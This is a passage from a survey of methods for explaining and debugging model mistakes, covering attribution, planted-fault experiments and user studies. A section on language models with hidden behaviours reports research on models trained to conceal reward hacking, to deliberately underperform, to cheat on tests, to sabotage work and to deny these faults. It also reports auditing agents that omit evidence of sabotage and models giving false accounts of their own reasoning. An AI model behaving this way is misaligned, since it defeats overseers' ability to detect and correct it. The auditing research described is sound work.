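where n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative result means that the model would do better on the failed case without z. For the scarred X-ray, the most negative scores might belong to tagged images of patients with pneumonia. A developer who looked through them would see what they have in common, or might find that some have the wrong diagnosis.

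The size of the matrix H is a serious obstacle. For the pneumonia network, which has 6,963,081 parameters, H would have about 48 trillion entries. TracIn (2020) avoids H by comparing the two gradients at several points saved during training. TRAK (2023) compresses the gradients with random projections and averages the results over several trained models. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic used an approximation of H to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

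These methods are better at suggesting examples to inspect than at predicting the effect of a repair. The formula assumes a small change around a single best solution, which training a large neural network seldom reaches. If 1,000 training images share a tag, leaving out any one of them makes almost no difference, because the model learns the same rule from the other 999. The developer has to recognise the group, change all of it and train again.

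### Tracing a mistake through the model

Activation patching looks for the place inside the model where the mistake arises. The developer runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the scarred X-ray with and without its tag. During a second run on the tagged version, the developer replaces the activations of one component with those from the untagged run. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the component's share of the tag's effect is

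(0.9 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 83 per cent

This is an experiment on the model itself, so it provides stronger evidence than a heat map. But it traces only the difference between the two inputs, so a pair that differs only in the tag cannot show what the haze does. Tan and colleagues point out that suitable pairs are often hard to construct for real failures of language models. The effect of a single component can also look small when other components carry the same signal, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi inferred for their attention head.

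An attribution graph maps the full chain of steps from input to output. Suppose a language model answers "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph might show "Dallas" activating a feature for Texas, which activates another for large Texan cities, which raises the score of "Houston" above that of "Austin". The developer could then weaken the "large cities" feature and check whether the answer changes.

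Some graphs use features from trained dictionaries such as those in sparse autoencoders. According to Tan and colleagues, these need a lot of computation, short prompts and considerable expertise. Their own method starts from Δℓ and passes it backwards through the layers. Each internal state i receives a relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

where Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part of state j's relevance that comes from state i. This is cheaper and needs no dictionary, but the states do not come with names like "Texas". Both kinds of graph rely on approximations, so the developer needs to confirm an important link by changing it in the original model.

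### Why methods disagree

Two methods can disagree about one case even with the same model and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

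Mathematical conditions alone do not determine which attribution method to use, because a developer still has to decide which conditions matter. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients is unique under other sets of conditions.

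*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods disagree on tables, text and images. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk scores from seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to an average of about one word or fewer out of each method's top 11.

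For images, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. That low correlation probably overstates how differently a developer would read the two methods' maps, because maps can differ at nearly every pixel and still highlight the same object.

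The way a feature is divided into categories can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one feature, age, into bands. Under all six conditions, the Kernel SHAP score for age changed by more than it varied between repeated runs. The LIME score did so under only two, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. Between 45 and 94 per cent of cases had a large change in SHAP scores but kept the same predicted class. A developer could easily mistake this for a change in the model.

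*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, training might produce either of two equally accurate classifiers, one that uses the tag and one that uses the time stamp. A faithful ranking has to put the tag first for one and the time stamp first for the other, so it can change when the developer retrains. A ranking that stays the same is either wrong about one of the classifiers or leaves the two features unranked. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about the data from one model's ranking, but a weaker one to using the ranking for debugging, where the developer wants to know what this particular model does.

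Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different things. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing baselines and definitions of "missing", and then measuring sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. The checks would resolve the disagreements in the baseline table, but not the example with the smaller of two numbers.

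Practitioners seldom work this way. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often encountered disagreements between explanations. In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the criminal risk model and chose which to rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7 per cent. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a better match with their intuition (32 per cent), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Of the 14 who had faced such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and only two used a measure such as fidelity.

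Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly risky when debugging, because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Measures of faithfulness are better but not decisive, because, as Sun notes, they rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But methods can agree on an incorrect explanation, and a newly trained model may not have the bug the developer was looking for.

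Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients would not be enough either. For models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than guessing at how changing a feature would affect the output for inputs near the one being explained. The proof concerns the worst case, without further assumptions about the model, but a small example shows how a score can mislead. Suppose the probabilities were 0.6 with neither cue, 0.1 with the tag alone, 0.4 with the opacity alone and 0.9 with both. The tag's Shapley value would be (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, yet painting over it would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and correct the mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on altered inputs, such as X-rays with the tag painted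 out.

### From an explained mistake to a repair

Explaining a single mistake gives the developer a guess about the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for one prediction without mattering for the model as a whole. If the tag caused one randomly chosen error, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it causes at least 5 per cent of such errors. If it caused all of ten randomly chosen errors, the lower limit rises to about 74 per cent. This calculation does not hold for errors the developer picked because they looked suspicious.

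Ribeiro and colleagues propose choosing cases for inspection by looking for a few explanations that together cover the most important features. They also tested whether explanations could help repair a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the test set but on only 57 per cent of a new collection of web pages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, nearly always in the atheism group.

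Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then each looked at ten explained predictions and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier and passed it to new workers, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and it improved more when the method chose the examples than when they were random. Each worker took less than four minutes per round. However, everyone saw LIME explanations, so the experiment does not show how much better these worked than a plain list of common words. Deleting a word is also an unusually direct repair, because a developer cannot delete haze from a neural network in the same way.

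A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. Suppose the developer crops the tags out of all 100 portable X-rays in the test set, and the classifier then performs on them as it does on other images. Its false alarms would fall from 40 to one or two, but it would find only 42 of the 60 pneumonia cases, where before it found them all. Accuracy on portable images would rise from 60 per cent to about 80. But if a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm would rise from the equivalent of 40 false alarms to about 182. The developer would not discover this by checking only that the original mistake had disappeared. Before releasing the classifier, the developer would need to lower the threshold or train it on more portable images.

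### Asking a language model about its own mistake

A developer can ask a language model why it gave a wrong answer, but the model may produce its explanation by a different process from the one that produced the mistake. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

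*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own answers. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and the model may offer a reason that pleases the user. It can also give different answers and explanations when run again on the same input, so a single reply is weak evidence.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined explanations of real mistakes. Six leading models tried to identify the answer that a 17-year-old had written, then explained their choice after being told the correct answer. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotyped" in 68 of 114 sessions. Yet when it judged without hints, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. The study concludes that these explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a record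 of how the model reached its judgement. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, since a model could correctly name a bias and still be unable to avoid it. But it does show that a fluent explanation of a mistake doesn't indicate that the model will do better next time.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how the tested model would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

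(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, the result would be 20 per cent. The actual results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

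However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The study covers both right and wrong answers, so the figures for mistakes alone could be better or worse.

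Training may make models' explanations of their own answers more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method to find the word that mattered most to each answer, then trained models to name such words. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks, with signs of improvement on unfamiliar ones. But the models learned from the attribution method's results, so they could also have learned its errors.

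A developer can test a model's explanation of its own mistake in the same way as a suspicious patch on a heat map, by removing the supposed cause and running the model again. If a banking chatbot names a competitor and explains that the customer had asked for alternatives, the developer can remove that request and rerun the conversation several times. If the chatbot names the competitor just as often, the explanation was wrong.

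## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

When a developer tries to explain a real failure, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can solve this by planting a fault. They build a model with a known bug, confirm that the bug affects its outputs, and test whether an explanation reveals it. They also need a sound model for comparison, because a method that indicates a bug in every model is useless. The experiment with the bird classifier that relied on cacti used a planted fault.

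### Heat maps that ignore the model

The early experiments tested only whether a heat map depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what a model has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels before training. The models memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should differ from those of models trained on the right labels.

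Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. A developer who saw a crisp outline of a bird might conclude that the classifier had found the bird, when the outline came from the photograph.

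Randomising the top layers almost immediately scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but the bird remained visible in maps that showed only the scores' magnitude. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement because it shows only that a map responds to the model. Developers can discover that a model's weights are random without a heat map.

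### Four bugs and fifteen methods

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared 15 attribution methods on bugs that might occur in practice. They grouped the bugs by whether they originated in the training data, the model or the inputs at test time, and tested the methods on examples from each group.

| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
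|---|---|---|
| Spurious background (data) | Put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels (data) | Flipped 10 per cent of the training labels | Maps looked much the same with the right or wrong label |
| Lost weights (model) | Reset layers to random values, from the top down | Maps from one family of methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs (test time) | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Maps often looked like those from a model trained on clothes |

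The classifier had clearly learned to rely on the background, because it got 97 per cent of pictures "right" when they showed only sky or bamboo. The researchers scored each map by how closely it resembled an ideal one that put all the weight on the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard, but that standard used each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compared each method with itself.

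To study wrong labels, the researchers compared maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the image's correct label and one with a wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. One would expect this if a map mainly shows where the evidence is, because a dog mislabelled "bird" is still the most distinctive thing in its photograph. Methods that rank training examples seem better suited to this bug, and Adebayo and colleagues found them promising in a first trial.

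The methods that hardly responded to lost weights include guided backpropagation, PatternNet and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They all change the rules for passing scores back from the output to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues proved in 2019 that the product of the matrices these methods use converges to a matrix of rank one. Multiplying any scores by such a matrix gives the same pattern, only stronger or weaker. The higher layers, where the network combines its evidence into a decision, can therefore change the map's brightness but hardly its shape. If the X-ray classifier's bug were in those layers, the map would look the same before and after the repair.

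The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, mostly because of the predictions and rarely because of the maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

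It was sensible for the participants to judge the model by its predictions when these were plainly wrong. But they could do so because they knew what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might behave differently with an unfamiliar task.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew the background was to blame and checked whether the maps highlighted it, but a developer would not know the cause beforehand. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of training images. In one task, estimating a child's age from a hand X-ray, the tag appeared on the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from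 other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as sound if none of the signals moved more than 10 per cent.

For tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's heat maps highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. In a dog-breed task, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A heat map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

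The researchers also compared the two models' maps on X-rays without a tag, which may be the only kind a developer looks at before suspecting a fault. For three of the four methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which the researchers class as weak, so the fault did change the maps. A developer would still find the change hard to notice, because they have only one of the two models and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from faulty and sound models, and argues that some methods may detect unsuspected faults. However, a developer who has only one model may not see a difference that was measured by comparing two.

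Blur was even harder to detect. TCAV, which tests for a named concept, raised no false alarms about the model without a planted fault. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blurred background even when they tested for blur. This is discouraging for the developer who wants to know whether the pneumonia classifier relies on haze.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, the researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but did not warn the others. The table gives the median rating, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

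| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. The median ratings suggest a slightly milder conclusion, because participants who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3 even without a warning. A 3 would not stop a release, but it might lead a team to re-examine the model. Ratings of the two models did not differ among participants who saw influence functions, which in this study showed the most influential training images.

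### An algorithm in place of the person

Studies with people are expensive, so most of them test only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participants with an algorithm in a method called SimEval. To test explanations for debugging, they create many datasets, plant a bug in some of them, train a model on each and compute explanations. They train a second model, the simulated user, to tell from the explanations which models have the bug. Its accuracy on new cases measures how much information the explanations contain about the bug.

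They tried this with a bug in income data. For 10 per cent of the people earning more than $50,000, they replaced the recorded age with the average, 38, an error that careless handling of missing values might cause. They also gave the task to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each type of explanation. Each worker practised on 15 cases with feedback and then judged another 15.

| Explanation | Simulated user, 10 data points per case | Simulated user, 1,000 data points per case | People |
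|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| Curves of an additive model | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 57% | 67% | 41% |

The same two explanations were useful to both the simulated user and the workers, but the simulated user was far more accurate. Tests with the simulated user also showed that ten data points were too few, so Chen and colleagues gave the workers scatter plots of 1,000 points.

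The results were almost reversed when the task was to judge whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. With LIME, the simulated user scored 99.7 per cent and people scored 69 per cent. With SHAP, an additive model or no explanation, the simulated user scored below 65 per cent and people below 50. A method that is nearly useless for finding one bug can therefore be the best for answering a different question about the same kind of model. In a third task, predicting the model's output, LIME again gave the best results for both the simulated user and people. People in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal had scored 82 per cent with LIME and 71 per cent without an explanation.

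SimEval works best for ruling out unhelpful explanations. If an algorithm cannot find the bug in the explanations after extensive training, people will probably struggle too. A high score is less informative, because the simulated user learned from labelled examples of buggy and sound models, which a developer facing an unknown bug does not have. The crowd workers also had labelled examples, so their results measure how well people recognise a known bug rather than how well they discover a new one.

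### A shared collection of buggy models

Each of these teams built its own faulty models, so their results are hard to compare. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed a shared collection of faulty text classifiers in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. It would concentrate on hidden faults, where the model gives right answers for wrong reasons. They point out that resetting a model's weights, as in the 2020 tests, is a poor test of explanations because ordinary performance scores would expose the damage.

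They describe a planted cue d, such as a word, by two proportions:

productivity = (texts with d in their most common class) / (texts with d)

coverage = (texts with d) / (all texts)

Both have to be high enough for the model to learn the cue instead of something better. Researchers can check that it has by testing the model on the original data, where its performance should drop. The cue should also look natural. Earlier researchers had inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones at random places, which produced ungrammatical sentences that a reader could spot without an explanation of the model. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review that contained "movie". Each remaining sentence was genuine, yet the trained model correctly classified only 47.5 per cent of test reviews containing "movie".

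Those reviews made up less than 3.3 per cent of the data, so a developer could easily miss them. Most experiments avoid this problem by showing people only the affected cases. Someone who reads explanations of randomly chosen reviews would need about 90 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one with "movie" in it, and would probably need to see several to notice the pattern. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a developer who looks at the wrong cases.

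### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have since built such a collection for language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing what it was trained to do discovered the objective. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

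A team cannot repeat such an exercise once it knows the answer, so researchers began using AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations or favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more thorough than the other. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because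 a developer could still have nine wrong guesses to check.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
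| Chat and records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the agent used the same tools poorly, and it never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Two of the other tools made the results worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false reports.

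Tools that look inside the model helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the less thorough training against confession. On these targets, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes gave the agent a useful clue. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 by fixing the first words with a helper.

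The hardest models were trained on demonstrations and trained more thoroughly not to confess. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat.

The agent sometimes failed to diagnose a fault even when it had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder's features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". Similarly, in the 2020 study, many people saw that the heat maps looked wrong, and some still recommended the model.

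None of the tools let the agent search the training data, so AuditBench cannot show how interpretability compares with such a search. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange with these models, because searching 40,000 documents that describe the planted behaviour outright would probably reveal it quickly, whereas the data behind a natural fault seldom describes the fault. A model's developer can also use introspection adapters, which Anthropic presented in April 2026 and which train a language model to report the behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

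In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audits by training three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, and adding two harmless ones. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to classify the five models. The researcher got all five right by reading transcripts, while the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

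Transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage and even statements of intent. The agent usually noted this in its summaries of individual transcripts but left it out of the overall report, and the average scores did not stand out because the harmless models also behaved erratically. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The task was easier than a real audit because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing and the researcher knew to look for sabotage.

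### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted faults can leave traces that natural faults do not. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a language model whether it held any surprising beliefs was an effective way to expose a planted one, because the training documents tended to present the fact as surprising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a single narrow topic also leaves traces inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Image experiments have a similar weakness, because a planted cue such as sky behind every bird in the training set is stronger than most accidental patterns in real data.

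When a planted fault is easier to detect than real ones, a method's failure on it is informative. A method that cannot reveal a blurred background that determines a model's answers is unlikely to reveal a fainter influence. Success on such a fault is only weak evidence that the method will work on real ones. However, some planted faults are harder to detect than real ones. The models in AuditBench were trained to hide their faults, unlike an ordinary classifier that relies on a scanner tag, so a tool that fails against them could still work on an ordinary bug.

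Researchers can also vary how they plant the fault. In AuditBench, average success ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours, so a benchmark with only one type would have given a misleading picture of the tools. Even with this variety, an agent gets no credit for finding one of the faults that the original language model already had.

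The most direct reply is to try the same method on natural faults. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. They train the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small fraction p of the weights available for training, and compare the result with training all of them:

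R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all)

A high R for a small p suggests that the model already had the tendency. The researchers first tried the training test on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. The test distinguished these models from sound ones, which ten types of adversarial prompt could not do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model.

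The next experiments tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Gemma 3, a Google model that expresses apparent distress in long conversations, needed fewer weights to learn to express it openly than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

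This is good evidence that at least one method works on both planted and natural faults, though it includes only two natural examples. Safety training could also explain the Qwen result, if it had made the model resistant to angry outbursts and advice to take drugs but not to false claims about code. It would not explain the Gemma result, since safety training does little to discourage Greek. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The test also requires examples of the suspected behaviour and does not reveal which prompts trigger that behaviour.

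## Experiments with people looking for faults

When Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers to spot a bug in income data, they gave one group only the model's predictions. They needed this group to tell how much the explanations contributed to the other workers' success. Several studies of people looking for faults have no such group, so they show how well people do with explanations but not whether people would do worse without them.

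### What an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by the decisions people make with it. Someone has to choose an action, such as releasing a model or holding it back, without knowing the true state of affairs, such as whether the model has a fault. A utility function scores each combination of action and state. The value of the explanation is

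B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

where B is the average score that people achieve.

Suppose reviewers check 100 classifiers before release, and 30 have a hidden fault. Each faulty classifier they release counts as a loss of five units, and each sound one they hold back counts as a loss of one.

| | Faulty ones released | Sound ones held back | Right decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
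| Reviewers without explanations | 15 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Reviewers with explanations | 9 | 11 | 80 | 56 |
| Release everything | 30 | 0 | 70 | 150 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The explanations add only five right decisions, but they reduce the total loss by 29 units because each missed fault adds so much to the loss. However, holding back every classifier without looking at any gives a loss of 70 units, 15 less than the reviewers' loss without explanations. So telling the reviewers to be more cautious could have produced 15 of the 29 units of improvement.

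For this reason, Guo and colleagues also calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do knowing only how common the faults are, and how well they would do with all the information about each case. If perfect use of that information brought the cost down to 20 units, that would be 50 units less than holding everything back. The reviewers with explanations would have achieved 14 units of that reduction.

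Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heat maps of influential words raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by seven. Much of the gain may therefore not have depended on which words the maps highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by two points at most. Those explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already reflected.

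This matches a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people making decisions with AI help and found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Most such research concerns people who use a model's predictions, but a developer has a different task. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from an input and its prediction cannot help an ideal decision-maker, who could already extract everything relevant from the input. The proof takes the model as given, whereas in debugging the developer doesn't fully know the model, so an explanation can provide information that the developer could not get from the input.

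One debugging task was to tell from a sparse autoencoder's features whether a model had learned from toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information needed. But the reviewer, a language model standing in for a person, improved by only two percentage points when given three features and by four when given five.

### Performance: describing where a model fails

Slice discovery algorithms such as Domino and PlaneSpot group a model's errors, but a person usually still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this correctly. The model detected objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs, and the researchers did not plant any faults in it.

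Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. Participants did not know where each group came from. For each group they wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that fitted it.

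This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers searched the dataset for photographs that matched its description and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description (of 20) |
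|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's result differed significantly from that for random errors. The two algorithms' groups were about equally easy to describe, but the hypotheses based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong half the time. A group's coherence did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, the hypothesis was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

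Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza and the model misses the broccoli in 40 of them, its usual error rate. An algorithm could put 18 of those 40 in one group. Everyone who looked at the group would see pizza and wrongly conclude that pizza confuses the model.

The three participants who looked at each group also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only 25 per cent of the algorithms' groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30 per cent. A developer working alone would not discover that a colleague interpreted the same photographs differently.

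The comparison with random errors makes this good evidence that Domino helps, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The reported standard errors, about seven percentage points for each method, appear to treat every hypothesis as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and each group produced three. The study also covers only one model and objects that anyone can recognise, and people would probably find groups of X-rays harder to describe.

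Several participants wanted to see more photographs to test their descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), though they did not measure this. They therefore recommend tools that retrieve examples that contradict a hypothesis.

### Overall logic: data scientists and a flawed income model

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise for 11 other data scientists and researchers at a large technology company. Each participant was given a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five with SHAP scores for a model made of decision trees.

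| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors were not enough to improve the model | 8 |
| The average age, 38, stood in for missing ages | 4 |
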